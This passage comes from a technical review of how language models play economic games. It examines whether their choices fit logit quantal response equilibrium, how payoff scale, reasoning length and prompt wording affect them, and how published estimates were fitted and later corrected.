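Each choice makes sense given the forecast, but QRE also requires the forecasts to match how the opponent plays, and they do not. At a multiplier of 4, Qwen3.8 chose Left only 2.3 per cent of the time as Column. Against that opponent in the $100 game, Top is worth $107 to Row and Bottom $198, yet Qwen3.8 chose Top 99.4 per cent of the time as Row. If it had been playing a copy of itself, it would have made a $91 mistake in nearly every game. No value of λ allows this, because a logit player with accurate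 beliefs chooses the better action at least half the time. But the prompt described the opponent only as another participant, so equal probabilities were not an unreasonable guess. People also tend to underestimate their opponents.

Forecasts can vary between replies from the same model. Eight of the ten replies that Foster read from Gemini 3.8 Flash as Row judged Left likely enough to justify Top. In the other two, Gemini predicted that Column would anticipate this and chose Bottom. (Two of the ten named the 2001 experiment by Goeree and Holt from which Foster had taken the game, so Gemini may have been drawing partly on published results.)

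This variation resembles Friedman's noisy beliefs more than a quantal response. If a model's choices vary only because its forecasts vary, there is no reason to expect fewer mistakes when the scale factor rises.

### Randomness in the argument

When a model reasons in writing, the sampling program draws every word of the argument at random. The argument has usually settled which letter the model will choose before it begins its last sentence, which in Foster's experiment had to start "Therefore, I choose". The score gap is then very large and is a poor measure of how likely the model was to choose that action before it began reasoning.

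Haiku 5.5, the successor to Claude Haiku 4.5, illustrates this in the role of Column. Foster read twenty of its replies, and in all of them Haiku worked out the equilibrium mix, in which Left and Right earn Column the same amount on average. It then broke the tie by looking at the two players' joint earnings in the ten replies that chose Left, and by picking the action with the larger equilibrium probability in the ten that chose Right. Both arguments apply equally well when every payoff is ten times as large, so there is no reason to expect higher stakes to make the choice between them less random.

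*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) provides experimental evidence that the argument in a model's reasoning influences its choice. Models became more likely to choose protection when the experimenters took otherwise matched reasoning texts and inserted reasoning that prioritized protecting a particular subject. Lengthening the reasoning did not have the same effect. In several models, a higher reasoning setting made that choice less common.

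Temperature has no simple relationship with λ when a model reasons before choosing an action. Halving the temperature doubles the log-odds between any two candidate tokens at each step, but the probability of the final action is a sum over all the lines of reasoning that could lead to it. The log-odds of the final action may therefore rise by more or less than a factor of two, depending on how probability is spread across those lines of reasoning.

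### Logit choice from fine-tuning

There is nevertheless a mathematical reason to expect something like a logit response from a language model. Developers commonly fine-tune a model by rewarding good replies while penalizing it for moving away from a reference model, usually an earlier version of itself. For each prompt, the training looks for reply probabilities π that maximize

average reward − β · KL(π, π_ref),

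where π_ref stands for the reference model's probabilities. The KL divergence measures how far π is from π_ref, and β sets the size of the penalty.

Suppose there are only two possible replies, with rewards r₁ and r₂. The reference model gives the first reply probability p, and the new model gives it probability P. The objective becomes

P·r₁ + (1 − P)·r₂ − β[P ln(P/p) + (1 − P) ln((1 − P)/(1 − p))].

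Setting the derivative with respect to P to zero gives

ln(P/(1 − P)) = ln(p/(1 − p)) + (r₁ − r₂)/β.

If the reference model gives both actions equal probability, the first term on the right is zero, and this is the logit response with λ = 1/β. The problem is then the same as Stahl's, which penalizes accuracy, because moving away from a 50–50 reference reduces the entropy of the choice. *Investigating Regularization of Self-Play Language Models* (2024) gives the general solution, which it credits to Rafailov and colleagues (2023). Each reply's probability is proportional to its reference probability times the exponential of its reward divided by β. If the reward depends only on the final action, adding up the probabilities of the replies that lead to each action gives a formula of the same form, so reasoning in writing does not by itself rule out logit choice.

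*Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026) points out that multiplying both the reward and β by the same positive number leaves the optimum unchanged. In QRE, a change in λ can likewise offset a change in the scale factor. *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF* (2026) calls β a temperature parameter, but β applies during training, whereas a user can change the sampling temperature afterwards.

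The reward in these formulas comes from human raters, a model of their preferences or an automatic check, and it may not match the payoffs in a prompt. The next table shows how often a fully optimized model would choose the worse of two actions under three possible rewards, with β = 0.25 and a reference model that gives both actions equal probability.

| Reward in training | $2 or $1 | $4 or $1 | $20 or $10 |
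|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the better action, 0 for the worse | 1.8% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
| Payoff as a share of the better action's payoff | 11.9% | 4.7% | 11.9% |
| Payoff in dollars | 1.8% | 0.0006% | practically 0% |

Only a reward in dollars produces the scale effect that logit QRE predicts. Developers have little reason to use such a reward across many different tasks, because the prompts with the largest sums would dominate training. A fixed reward for a correct answer seems more natural for a game with a clear best action, and it makes errors equally common at all stakes, as in the noisy Nash model. Training may also stop well short of the optimum.

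### Caution learned from human writing

People often write about taking more care when more is at stake, so a model trained on such writing might become more careful when a prompt mentions large sums. This effect would depend on how the prompt describes the stakes, so the words "your life savings" could matter more than an extra zero. Even a model that imitated people perfectly might not show constant precision, since students played Games A and C almost identically.

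Han and colleagues argue that their results contradict the simplest version of this explanation. Their five models often responded to the scale factor in opposite directions, whereas stakes tend to affect people in a given game in the same direction across studies. Much of the change also occurred at scale factors of 1 or below, where no human participant would notice a meaningful difference. Han and colleagues do not rule out that the models learned a distorted version of the human response.

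Larger sums can also make a model's choices less consistent. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) scores models on how closely their choices fit a consistent set of preferences. Qwen's score fell substantially when the experimenters multiplied the stakes by 10, 100 and 1,000. Varying the temperature between 0 and 1 had no significant effect on the models' scores. These were individual decisions rather than games, but greater care at higher stakes should have made Qwen's choices more consistent.

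### Whether models reason longer when more is at stake

Stakes could still reduce errors indirectly if they led models to reason for longer, as a larger prize did with people. In *Late but Valuable* (2026), a model had to decide whether to stop when there was no time left for further work. It returned the best action in 668 of 1,200 cases with low-effort reasoning, but in only 74 (6 per cent) without reasoning. Random choice among a handful of actions would have done far better than 6 per cent, so reasoning mostly corrected a systematic error here. The result in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models* (2026) is closer to an increase in precision, because the choices of gpt-oss-20b followed its beliefs more sharply when it reasoned more.

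Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Hard, Not Smart*, tested whether the value of a correct answer affects how long models reason. They gave seven models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with a fixed number of reasoning tokens to share among the questions. In the part of the experiment on value, each question was worth a random number of points from 1 to 15, which the model could see from the start. The table shows the average correlations between the number of tokens a model used on a question and three features of that question.

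| | 5 questions | 10 questions | 20 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in the exam | −0.17 | −0.38 | −0.48 |
| Difficulty | 0.33 | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Point value | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.11 |

The models mostly worked through the questions in order and put less effort into later ones, largely regardless of how many points each was worth. Telling them to plan their effort did not help. For the five open-weight models on the longest exams, the correlation between effort and point value fell from 0.16 to 0.08. In a similar experiment with programming questions, the correlation averaged about 0.02.

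Other studies link the length of reasoning to difficulty. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) reports that five reasoning models wrote more on puzzles that took people longer, with correlations between 0.16 and 0.30. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) finds a similar relationship for GPT-OSS-120B in problems that require inferring an explanation, after controlling for prompt length. Chance also affects how long the reasoning runs. According to *Beyond the Opening* (2026), reasoning that starts with "Okay" or "Alright" tends to be longer than reasoning that starts with "To" or "First", even when the experimenters impose the first word.

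Multiplying every payoff in a game by ten doesn't make the strategic problem harder, so a model whose reasoning length depends mainly on difficulty would reason for about as long as before. Widening only the gap between two actions' payoffs might even shorten its reasoning, because the comparison becomes easier.

However, exams are an imperfect guide to games. Fan and colleagues tested whether models divide a limited budget among questions according to their value, so more effort on one question meant less for the others. An agent playing a single game faces no such trade-off. It might reason for longer when playing for $1,000 than for $10, even if it could not ration its effort across an exam.

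## How well quantal response equilibrium fits language-model play

A language model's design doesn't guarantee that its choices follow payoffs, so researchers have to test whether they do. They usually collect choices in a game, find the precision λ at which QRE fits them best, and measure the remaining discrepancy. Three research groups have done this with QRE or an extension of it. The fits are mostly poor, and one group later withdrew many of its first conclusions.

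### Estimating precision and measuring misfit

Suppose an agent chooses between the same two actions 200 times and picks the better one, which is worth 1 point more, 176 times. For any λ, the logit formula gives the better action a probability P, so the full sequence of choices has probability P¹⁷⁶(1 − P)²⁴. Maximum likelihood estimation selects the λ that maximizes this probability. The maximum is at P = 0.88, the observed share, which corresponds to λ = 1.99.

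In a game, an analyst can fit one player's λ using the payoff gap calculated from the opponent's observed choices, or solve for the equilibrium at each λ and compare both players' choices with it. The second method is stricter because it also tests whether the players forecast each other correctly.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far a prediction is from the observed frequencies. For each possible outcome, let f be its observed share and m the probability that the model gives it. Then

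KL = Σ f ln(f/m).

KL divergence is zero if the prediction matches the observed frequencies exactly, and it becomes very large if the prediction gives almost no probability to an action that is often chosen. In the example, λ = 1 predicts the better action 73.1 per cent of the time, and the KL divergence is 0.88 ln(0.88/0.731) + 0.12 ln(0.12/0.269), or 0.066. Multiplying this by the 200 choices gives 13.3, the difference in log-likelihood between λ = 1 and the best-fitting λ. The record of choices is about 580,000 times less probable at λ = 1 than at the best-fitting λ. Minimizing KL divergence and maximizing likelihood always select the same λ.

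### Pairs of models and groups of people

The largest comparison uses twelve games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura published in 2008 with data from human players. Each player has two actions, and, as in Game A, the only equilibrium is in mixed strategies. The people played in 108 groups, each with four Row players and four Column players who met at random over 200 rounds.

Zhao and colleagues gave the same games to GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and the mini version of each, at a sampling temperature of 0.8. They combined every model as Row with every model as Column, including itself, which makes 36 combinations per game and 432 in total. They also combined each model's choices with the human frequencies for the other role, although no person played against a model. They estimated a separate λ, shared by both players, for each combination in each game.

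| Players | Number of fits | Mean KL, logit QRE | Mean KL, correlated QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 12 | 0.009 | 0.004 |
| Two models | 432 | 0.243 | 0.235 |
| One model and people | 144 | 0.089 | 0.100 |

Logit QRE's prediction error was 26 times as large for the models' play as for human play. A prediction that all four outcomes are equally likely has an error of at most ln 4, or 1.39.

Part of the contrast comes from the design. The people had 200 rounds to learn how often their opponents chose each action, while the models chose once, with no history. The human frequencies also average over 24 or 48 people in each role, which smooths out individual habits, whereas a pair of models has only one player in each role. If Row always chose Up in Game A and Column always chose Right, the best-fitting λ would be about 2 and the KL divergence 0.36, a poor fit whether the players were models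 or people.

### Sampling error and shared precision

Even a correct theory would not match a finite sample exactly. With four outcomes and 200 pairs of choices, the KL divergence between the observed frequencies and the true probabilities averages about (4 − 1)/(2 × 200), or 0.0075. Chance therefore accounts for only about 3 per cent of the average misfit of 0.243.

The shared λ could matter more, because in 360 of the 432 combinations the two players are different models, which may well differ in precision. Suppose one model plays Row in Game A without error and another plays Column at random. Each follows the logit rule exactly, but the closest QRE with a single λ is still off by 0.17. In games with a more lopsided equilibrium, it can be off by more than 0.5.

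The combinations of models and people suggest that mismatched precision is not the main cause of the misfit. They too have a single λ for two very different players, yet their average misfit is only 0.089. Replacing one of the two models with people removed almost two thirds of the misfit. It seems more likely that each model contributed its own misfit by choosing in ways that logit QRE does not allow. Fitting a separate λ for each role would settle the question.

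### Allowing the players' choices to be correlated

Zhao and colleagues proposed correlated QRE as a better description. It builds on Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a pair of actions at random and privately tells each player which one to take. The draw is an equilibrium if neither player can expect to gain by disobeying. At a traffic light, for example, a driver who sees green expects the cross traffic to have red, so has no reason to stop. The players' actions can depend on each other, whereas in ordinary QRE they are independent.

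Correlated QRE lets players obey instructions even when they could gain somewhat by disobeying. Each action has an allowance, and the probability that a player is told to take the action, multiplied by the player's expected gain from disobeying, cannot exceed that allowance. Many joint distributions usually satisfy these limits, and the theory selects the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one closest to making all outcomes equally likely. This is a correlated equilibrium if every allowance is zero, and it makes all outcomes equally likely if the allowances are large enough.

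Correlated QRE has four allowances in a game with two actions per player, while logit QRE has a single parameter. Zhao and colleagues chose the allowances to minimize the KL divergence, but the frequencies of four outcomes contain only three free numbers, because they must add up to one. A closer fit to the same data is therefore weak evidence for correlated QRE, and Zhao and colleagues did not test either theory on new data. Flexibility does not fully explain the closer fit, though, because with only one common allowance the average misfit for people was 0.0072, still below the 0.0093 of logit QRE.

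For pairs of models, correlated QRE reduced the average misfit by only 3 per cent, and without the seventh game logit QRE would have the lower average, by 0.002. The models had no way to coordinate, since each received a separate prompt with no shared signal, so any correlation in their choices must come from chance or from something the two prompts had in common. When Zhao and colleagues combined models with people, they multiplied the two sets of frequencies, which rules out correlation. Logit QRE fitted those combinations 11 per cent better than correlated QRE did.

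The Selten–Chmura games also test whether payoff gaps alone determine the models' choices. Games 1–6 are paired in order with Games 7–12. The two games in a pair differ only in bonuses that do not depend on the player's own action, as if Row in Game A received 5 extra points whenever Column played Left. These bonuses leave every payoff gap unchanged, so logit QRE with a given λ predicts the same choices in both games.

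Correlated QRE fitted pairs of models better than the other theory by 0.038 in the first game (95 per cent interval 0.035 to 0.043) and by 0.109 in the seventh (0.101 to 0.115). Neither theory's predictions depend on the bonuses, so the two differences would have been equal if the models had played both games in the same way. The bonuses must therefore have affected the models' choices. Luce's rule would allow this, because it depends on the ratio of expected payoffs, but a logit response with constant precision would not.

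### Where logit QRE fitted best

Zhao and colleagues also ran seven two-player games with three, five or seven actions per player. The three-action game has only one Nash equilibrium, a single pair of actions. GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini, playing themselves or each other, chose that pair 98 to 99 per cent of the time. Logit QRE fitted this well, since a large λ puts almost all the probability on the equilibrium. Correlated QRE fitted less well because it spreads probability over several outcomes.

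This success is weak evidence of how the models err, because a noisy Nash model that follows the equilibrium about 98 per cent of the time would also fit well. In 200 pairs of choices, a rate of 1 to 2 per cent amounts to two to four exceptions, too few to show whether larger mistakes are rarer than small ones.

Zhao and colleagues report an average misfit of 10.6 for logit QRE in this game, which cannot be right. At λ = 0, QRE gives each of the nine outcomes a probability of one ninth, so its misfit cannot exceed ln 9, or 2.20. The best-fitting λ must do at least as well. In one of the five-action games, the reported average is 7.4, although the limit there is 3.22. The fitting procedure must have failed in both games, and these are the two in which correlated QRE appears to have the largest advantage. Correlated QRE also fitted better in four of the other five games, but only by 0.06 to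 0.19. Logit QRE fitted better in the fifth, by 0.25.

### A correction to an earlier set of estimates

Pechon-Elkins and Chun set out to use λ as a measure of how well models reason strategically. In the first version of their paper, from early 2026, they estimated it for seven models in their bluffing game and in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They concluded that most models' estimates were well below human values of 1.0 to 2.5. In the prisoner's dilemma, Kimi K2's λ was 1.10 and every other model's was close to zero.

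They later checked these results against the models' raw replies and published a correction. Each model could use up to 1,024 tokens per reply, and some used them all on hidden reasoning without giving an answer. The program that read the replies then filled in a fixed action. In the bluffing game, it did this for 99.5 per cent of Kimi K2's moves and 86 per cent of GPT-5 mini's. In the prisoner's dilemma, it recorded defection for the 78 per cent of Kimi K2's replies that were empty. Because defection has the higher payoff in any single round, this default made Kimi K2 look like an unusually precise player.

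The payoffs in the first analysis were also wrong. Pechon-Elkins and Chun had written that players earned the number they claimed, plus 2 points for an unchallenged bluff, but the program gave 3 points to the player with the higher claim and settled challenges separately. With the actual payoffs, players in equilibrium bluff two thirds of the time, not 34 per cent, when their private number is 3 or lower. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore withdrew their claim that the models' bluffing had converged to within 4 per cent of equilibrium.

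They also dropped the comparison with people. λ depends on the unit of payoff, so a human estimate from a game with other payoffs cannot be used to judge a model's λ in this one.

The table shows the results for the five models with mostly usable replies in the bluffing game. The last two columns give the average log-likelihood per choice in games that Pechon-Elkins and Chun kept out of the estimation. Values closer to zero are better, and tossing a coin scores −0.693.

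| Model | λ, first version | λ, corrected | Bluff rate at 3 or lower | Score of a fixed bluff rate | Score of logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 0.61 | 1.11 | 10.9% | −0.363 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.39 | 0.85 | 29.1% | −0.605 | −0.693 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash* | 0.33 | 0.77 | 71.1% | −0.608 | −0.680 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.22 | 0.62 | 63.0% | −0.650 | −0.691 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.05 | 0.53 | 73.2% | −0.620 | −0.693 |

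*Pechon-Elkins and Chun had to recover many of its moves from truncated replies.

The fixed bluff rate is a single number for each model, estimated from the model's other games without using the payoffs. For all five models, it predicted better than logit QRE and at least as well as every other candidate, including the exact equilibrium. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V3, predicting a bluff two thirds of the time worked equally well.

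Logit QRE scored about the same as a coin toss because the best-fitting λ for the decision to bluff was almost always zero, the lowest value the theory allows. A λ of zero means that the models did not, on average, favour the option with the higher calculated payoff. The corrected λs are positive because they come from a different calculation, which covers all six possible claims. They may partly reflect the fact that the models avoided claims below their true number, which the rules forbade. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, whose overall bluff rate is close to the equilibrium rate, did not bluff with the right numbers. In equilibrium, a player always bluffs with a 1 or a 2 and never with a 3. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 50 per cent of the time with a 1, 82 per cent with a 2 and 88 per cent with a 3.

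In the prisoner's dilemma, the corrected λ is zero for all six models with usable data, even though they cooperated 85 to 99.5 per cent of the time. Cooperation is a mistake under QRE, so its predicted rate is never above half, and the closest fit is random play (λ = 0). For a model that cooperates 95 per cent of the time, this fit has a KL divergence of 0.49 per choice. Cooperating may well have been sensible, because the models could exchange messages and did not know how many rounds they would play.

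Small samples do not explain these failures. When Pechon-Elkins and Chun simulated players who followed the logit rule, their method recovered the true λ with almost no bias from as few as 18 games, except when λ was close to zero. Describing the bluffing game in more formal terms, with the same payoffs, increased GPT-4o mini's bluff rate eightfold but left Claude Haiku 4.5's unchanged, so λ estimated from one prompt may not apply to another.

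### Adding levels of reasoning

Ordinary QRE assumes that players forecast each other correctly, which neither people nor language models do reliably. In *Heterogeneous Quantal Response Equilibrium and Cognitive Hierarchies*, Rogers, Palfrey and Camerer (2008) developed an alternative called truncated QRE, in which players differ in precision and underestimate how precise the others are because they cannot imagine opponents above a certain level of precision. If everyone except the completely random players is made perfectly precise, truncated QRE becomes the cognitive hierarchy model, in which players take different numbers of reasoning steps and expect their opponents to take fewer.

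Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a version of truncated QRE to 22 models. They used 13 games, counting variants with different payoffs, and collected 30 choices from each model in each game. The theory has two parameters:

- τ is the average level of reasoning. The share of players at each level k follows a Poisson distribution with mean τ.
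- γ converts levels into precision. A player at level k has λ = γk, so a level-0 player chooses at random and higher levels respond more sharply to payoffs.

One of the games was a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual cooperation pays 3 each, mutual defection pays 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5 while the cooperator gets nothing. A level-0 player cooperates half the time. A level-1 player expects to meet only level-0 players and so to earn 1.5 points more by defecting. With γ = 1, this player cooperates 18 per cent of the time. With τ = 1, levels 0 and 1 are equally common, so a level-2 player expects opponents to cooperate 34 per cent of the time. Defecting is then worth 1.34 points more, and with λ = 2 this player cooperates 6 per cent of the time. Averaging over all levels gives a cooperation rate of 26 per cent.

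Many other pairs of parameters lead to the same rate:

| Average level, τ | γ | Cooperation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.64 | infinite | 26% |
| 1 | 1 | 26% |
| 2 | 0.43 | 26% |

The game yields one cooperation rate, but the theory fits it with two parameters, so an agent that cooperates 26 per cent of the time could be a shallow but precise reasoner or a deeper but noisier one. Games with three actions, or with different roles for the two players, provide more information. But with 30 choices, the frequency of each action has a margin of error of up to 18 percentage points.

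Jia and colleagues interpret τ as depth of strategic reasoning and rank the models by it. GPT-o1, GPT-o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 came first most often. However, a high τ does not always require deep reasoning. In one coordination game, players do not know which of two payoff tables applies, but the first action gives a higher payoff in both tables whatever the opponent does, so one step of reasoning is enough to find it. Yet six models received a τ of exactly 4.225 when the two tables were equally likely. If a model picks the first action all 30 times, a higher τ always fits slightly better, so no finite value is the best estimate. 4.225 is probably where the numerical search stopped.

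Low values of τ are just as ambiguous. GPT-o1's τ was 4.74 in a competitive game with three actions but only 0.14 in the prisoner's dilemma. A value that low means almost nine in ten players are at level 0 and choose at random. But truncated QRE, like ordinary QRE, cannot predict a cooperation rate above one half in this game, so a model that deliberately cooperated in every trial would also receive a τ close to zero. The prompt told the models to maximize their own payoff, which makes deliberate cooperation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

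*LLM Strategic Reasoning*, a later version of the same study by Jia, Yuan and colleagues, compares the fit of truncated QRE with that of random choice. This is a low standard, because the fixed bluff rate in the other study, which has no strategic content, also fit better than random choice.

### Precision fitted one game at a time

Jia and colleagues estimate τ and γ separately for each game, partly because γ can depend on the size of the payoffs. This keeps differences in γ out of the estimates of τ, but it also means that the fits don't test whether parameters from one game predict behaviour in another. Zhao and colleagues likewise estimated a new λ for every combination of players in every game, and Pechon-Elkins and Chun used only one set of payoffs in each of their games. Many of the fits are poor even with this freedom. Haile and colleagues proved that QRE can match any behaviour when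 the distribution of the disturbances is left open, but all three groups used the logit form, which fixes that distribution and so makes poor fits possible.

None of the three groups multiplied all the payoffs in a game by a common factor while holding precision fixed, so none tested whether errors become rarer as the stakes rise. Jia and colleagues came closest, with two variants of their competitive game. The high-stakes variant doubles every payoff except 8, which becomes 15. The low-stakes variant cuts the payoffs to between 20 and 30 per cent of their original size, which also changes their ratios. The estimated τ was higher at high stakes than at low stakes for 11 of the 22 models and lower for the other 11.

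This even split is not evidence that stakes have no effect, because Jia and colleagues estimated a new γ for each variant. A model's errors could therefore have become rarer even as its τ fell.

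## What language-model agents do when the stakes change

QRE's prediction about stakes concerns the scale factor, which Han and colleagues varied directly in tests of language-model agents by multiplying every penalty in the prisoner's dilemma. Other researchers varied how much a player gains by defecting, or added a sentence to the prompt. Models react to all of these changes, but often in opposite directions. One added sentence can change their behaviour more than a 100,000-fold increase in the penalties does.

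### Multiplying every penalty

Han and colleagues collected 10,000 games in August and September 2026 from five models: Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3 235B, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite. Each model played the ten-round game against a copy of itself at ten scale factors, with prompts in English, French, Vietnamese, Chinese and Arabic. One line of the prompt told each agent that it was either cooperative or selfish, which gives four pairings. Each model played ten games for every combination of scale factor, language and pairing. A model's 40,000 decisions used about 80,000 output tokens, or two per decision, so the agents must have answered without reasoning in writing.

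The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each model cooperated. Each entry averages 4,000 decisions.

| Scale factor, s | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 40.7 | 43.8 | 79.2 | 47.6 | 27.4 |
| 0.1 | 37.9 | 54.0 | 69.4 | 49.4 | 44.0 |
| 0.25 | 37.1 | 64.4 | 87.2 | 45.5 | 81.5 |
| 0.5 | 42.7 | 59.8 | 80.0 | 43.2 | 63.0 |
| 1 | 45.2 | 57.6 | 77.4 | 41.6 | 80.9 |
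| 2 | 44.4 | 63.7 | 71.0 | 42.7 | 91.0 |
| 5 | 42.4 | 68.0 | 69.7 | 41.9 | 85.5 |
| 10 | 43.5 | 63.3 | 75.4 | 42.2 | 87.7 |
| 100 | 40.7 | 66.3 | 73.4 | 39.9 | 65.4 |
| 1,000 | 40.1 | 65.3 | 68.2 | 41.1 | 86.5 |
| Range (from unrounded rates) | 8.1 | 24.3 | 19.0 | 9.5 | 63.6 |

Grok and GPT cooperated much more at s = 1,000 than at s = 0.01, while Gemini and Qwen cooperated less. Claude's cooperation rate was about the same at both ends and slightly higher in the middle. Averaging the five models hides much of this variation because their changes partly cancel out. The average varies by 15 percentage points across the scale factors, while the individual models vary by 25 points on average.

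Cooperation rates varied most at small scale factors. Between s = 0.01 and s = 1, Grok's rate varied by 54 points, GPT's by 21 and Gemini's by 18. Between s = 1 and s = 1,000, their rates varied by 26, 10 and 9 points, even though the increase in s was far larger. Claude's and Qwen's rates also varied more at or below s = 1 than above it.

The changes were also uneven. Grok's rate fell from 88 to 65 per cent between s = 10 and s = 100, then returned to 87 per cent at s = 1,000. Each rate has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the dip is too large to be due to chance.

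The cooperation rate of a sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, varied by only 7 points, drifting down from 64 to 58 per cent. Han and colleagues report it separately because its provider labelled it a preview, so other researchers may not be able to test the same version.

### Whether the effect is real

The highest of ten measured rates will always exceed the lowest, even if the scale factor has no effect. For Claude, sampling error alone would produce a range of about 4 or 5 points. Han and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the observed ranges were larger than chance would produce. They grouped the games into sets of ten that shared a model, a language and a pairing and differed only in the scale factor, s. They then shuffled the values of s within each set and recalculated the range.

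In 10,000 shuffles, 18 produced a range at least as large as the real one for Claude, and none did for any other model. The scale factor therefore affected every model, although the evidence is weakest for Claude.

Errors in reading the models' replies could also create false differences, as they did in Pechon-Elkins and Chun's first estimates. When Han and colleagues' program could not recognize a choice, it asked again up to twice and, if that failed, recorded defection. This default can only lower a measured cooperation rate, but if unreadable replies became more common as the numbers grew, cooperation would appear to fall with scale. Han and colleagues are therefore not quite right to argue that the default could hide an effect of scale but not create one.

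Any distortion is probably small. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite gave a readable answer on the first try in all 40,000 decisions. For the other models, Han and colleagues know only that each collection run included a check for whether more than 2 per cent of decisions had used the default. A difference of 2 points could matter for Claude or Qwen, but not for Grok.

Han and colleagues also repeated the Gemini games at four scale factors, and cooperation rates changed by at most 4 points. In a separate test, they printed the same penalties with three decimal places instead of two. This changed Gemini's cooperation rate by about 1 point, whereas raising s from 0.1 to 1 in the three-decimal format changed it by 10 points.

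### The first move and the last

A model's later moves depend partly on what its opponent has done, but its first move can depend only on the prompt. Across the ten scale factors, first-round cooperation varied by 76 percentage points for Grok, 37 for Gemini 3.5, 31 for GPT and 18 for Claude. These ranges are all larger than those for rounds 2 to 10. Sampling error is also larger for the first round, which has only 400 decisions at each scale factor, but it would typically produce a range of at most about 8 points. Qwen's range was 5 points, so its first moves show no clear effect of scale.

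Cooperation is easiest to identify as a mistake in the last round, because it cannot win the agents anything later. The rates in the table combine all ten rounds, so they do not show how often the models made this mistake. Han and colleagues do report that average cooperation followed a similar path over the ten rounds at s = 0.01, 1 and 1,000.

### When selfish agents cooperate more

At the two smallest scale factors, all five models cooperated more when the prompt called them selfish than when it called them cooperative. The next table shows the cooperation rates with the cooperative and selfish instructions, in that order, calculated from the averages and differences that Han and colleagues report.

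| s | Claude | GPT | Gemini | Qwen | Grok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 30 / 51 | 35 / 52 | 62 / 96 | 3 / 93 | 5 / 50 |
| 0.1 | 26 / 50 | 49 / 59 | 41 / 98 | 3 / 96 | 23 / 65 |
| 0.25 | 47 / 27 | 65 / 64 | 93 / 81 | 5 / 86 | 68 / 95 |
| 1 | 54 / 36 | 55 / 60 | 89 / 65 | 7 / 77 | 65 / 97 |
| 1,000 | 51 / 30 | 70 / 60 | 80 / 57 | 13 / 69 | 75 / 98 |

Claude's overall cooperation rate barely changed between s = 0.1 and s = 0.25, but the effects of the two instructions reversed. Cooperation rose from 26 to 47 per cent with the cooperative instruction and fell from 50 to 27 per cent with the selfish one. The 8-point range in the overall rate therefore greatly understates Claude's sensitivity to scale.

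Claude and Gemini stopped reversing the instruction as soon as some of the printed penalties exceeded 1. The largest penalty is exactly 1 at s = 0.1 and 2.5 at s = 0.25. Qwen and Grok reversed the instruction at every scale factor. Han and colleagues suggest that these two models may have taken "cooperative" to mean cooperating with the police. The sixth model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, followed the instruction at every scale factor.

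An overall rate near one half can come from very consistent behaviour. Qwen cooperated in 44 per cent of all its decisions, but in 60 per cent of its games an agent chose the same action in all ten rounds. This happened in only 9 per cent of Claude's games.

The effect of scale also depends on the language of the prompt. As s rose from 0.01 to 1,000, Claude's cooperation fell from 65 to 40 per cent in French but rose from 35 to 46 per cent in English. Grok's cooperation in English rose from 14 to 100 per cent. However, the translations also differ in content. The Arabic and Chinese prompts list penalties but tell the agent to maximize its reward, so a model that followed this instruction literally might have sought larger penalties.

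Han and colleagues compared the language models with a mathematical model of evolution, in which 100 players imitate others who earn more. The probability of imitation is a logistic function of the payoff difference, so a larger scale factor, s, makes these players more likely to copy the better strategy, much as it makes a logit player more likely to choose the better action. In the evolutionary model, the share of players who always defect rises from 27 per cent at s = 0.01 to almost 100 per cent at s = 100. Among the five language models, the share of players whose moves most resembled constant defection fell from 44 per cent at s = 0.01 to 28 per cent at s = 1,000. GPT and Grok account for most of this fall.

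### Earlier results with three scale factors

The same research group had already tested the effect of scale in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, December 2025). They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large, with scale factors of 0.1, 1 and 10 and prompts in English and Vietnamese.

The models again reacted differently. GPT-4o defected more as the penalties shrank, and Mistral Large defected more as they grew. Claude showed only a weak and inconsistent pattern. At s = 0.1 in Vietnamese, Claude appeared to misread the units and seek larger penalties, so its choices may not reflect a response to stakes. Play was broadly similar at s = 1 and s = 10, which fits the later finding that most of the change occurs at small scale factors.

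An earlier version of the paper by Han and colleagues used the same three models with all five languages. It concluded that higher stakes make models more cooperative, because each model cooperated more at s = 1 and s = 10 than at s = 0.1, although Mistral's rate hardly changed. Results from the newer models do not support that general conclusion, since Gemini and Qwen cooperated less as the penalties grew. Across the experiments, scale affected cooperation, but the size and direction of the effect depended on the model.

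### Changing how much defection gains

Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026), in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, varied the payoff gap in a prisoner's dilemma with rewards:

| | Opponent cooperates | Opponent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 10 | 0 |
| Defect | 10 + x | x |

Defecting earns x points more than cooperating in any one round, whatever the opponent does, so the payoff gap can be calculated without predicting the opponent's move. Pal and colleagues tested every whole-number value of x from 0 to 10. They told the models that the game had several rounds and asked for an opening move, then for the next move after each possible outcome of the previous round. They asked each question 50 times, using settings that make most models' answers nearly deterministic.

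After a round in which both players had defected, the models cooperated this often (in per cent):

| x | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 72 | 94 | 98 | 96 |
| 2 | 100 | 34 | 10 | 94 | 100 |
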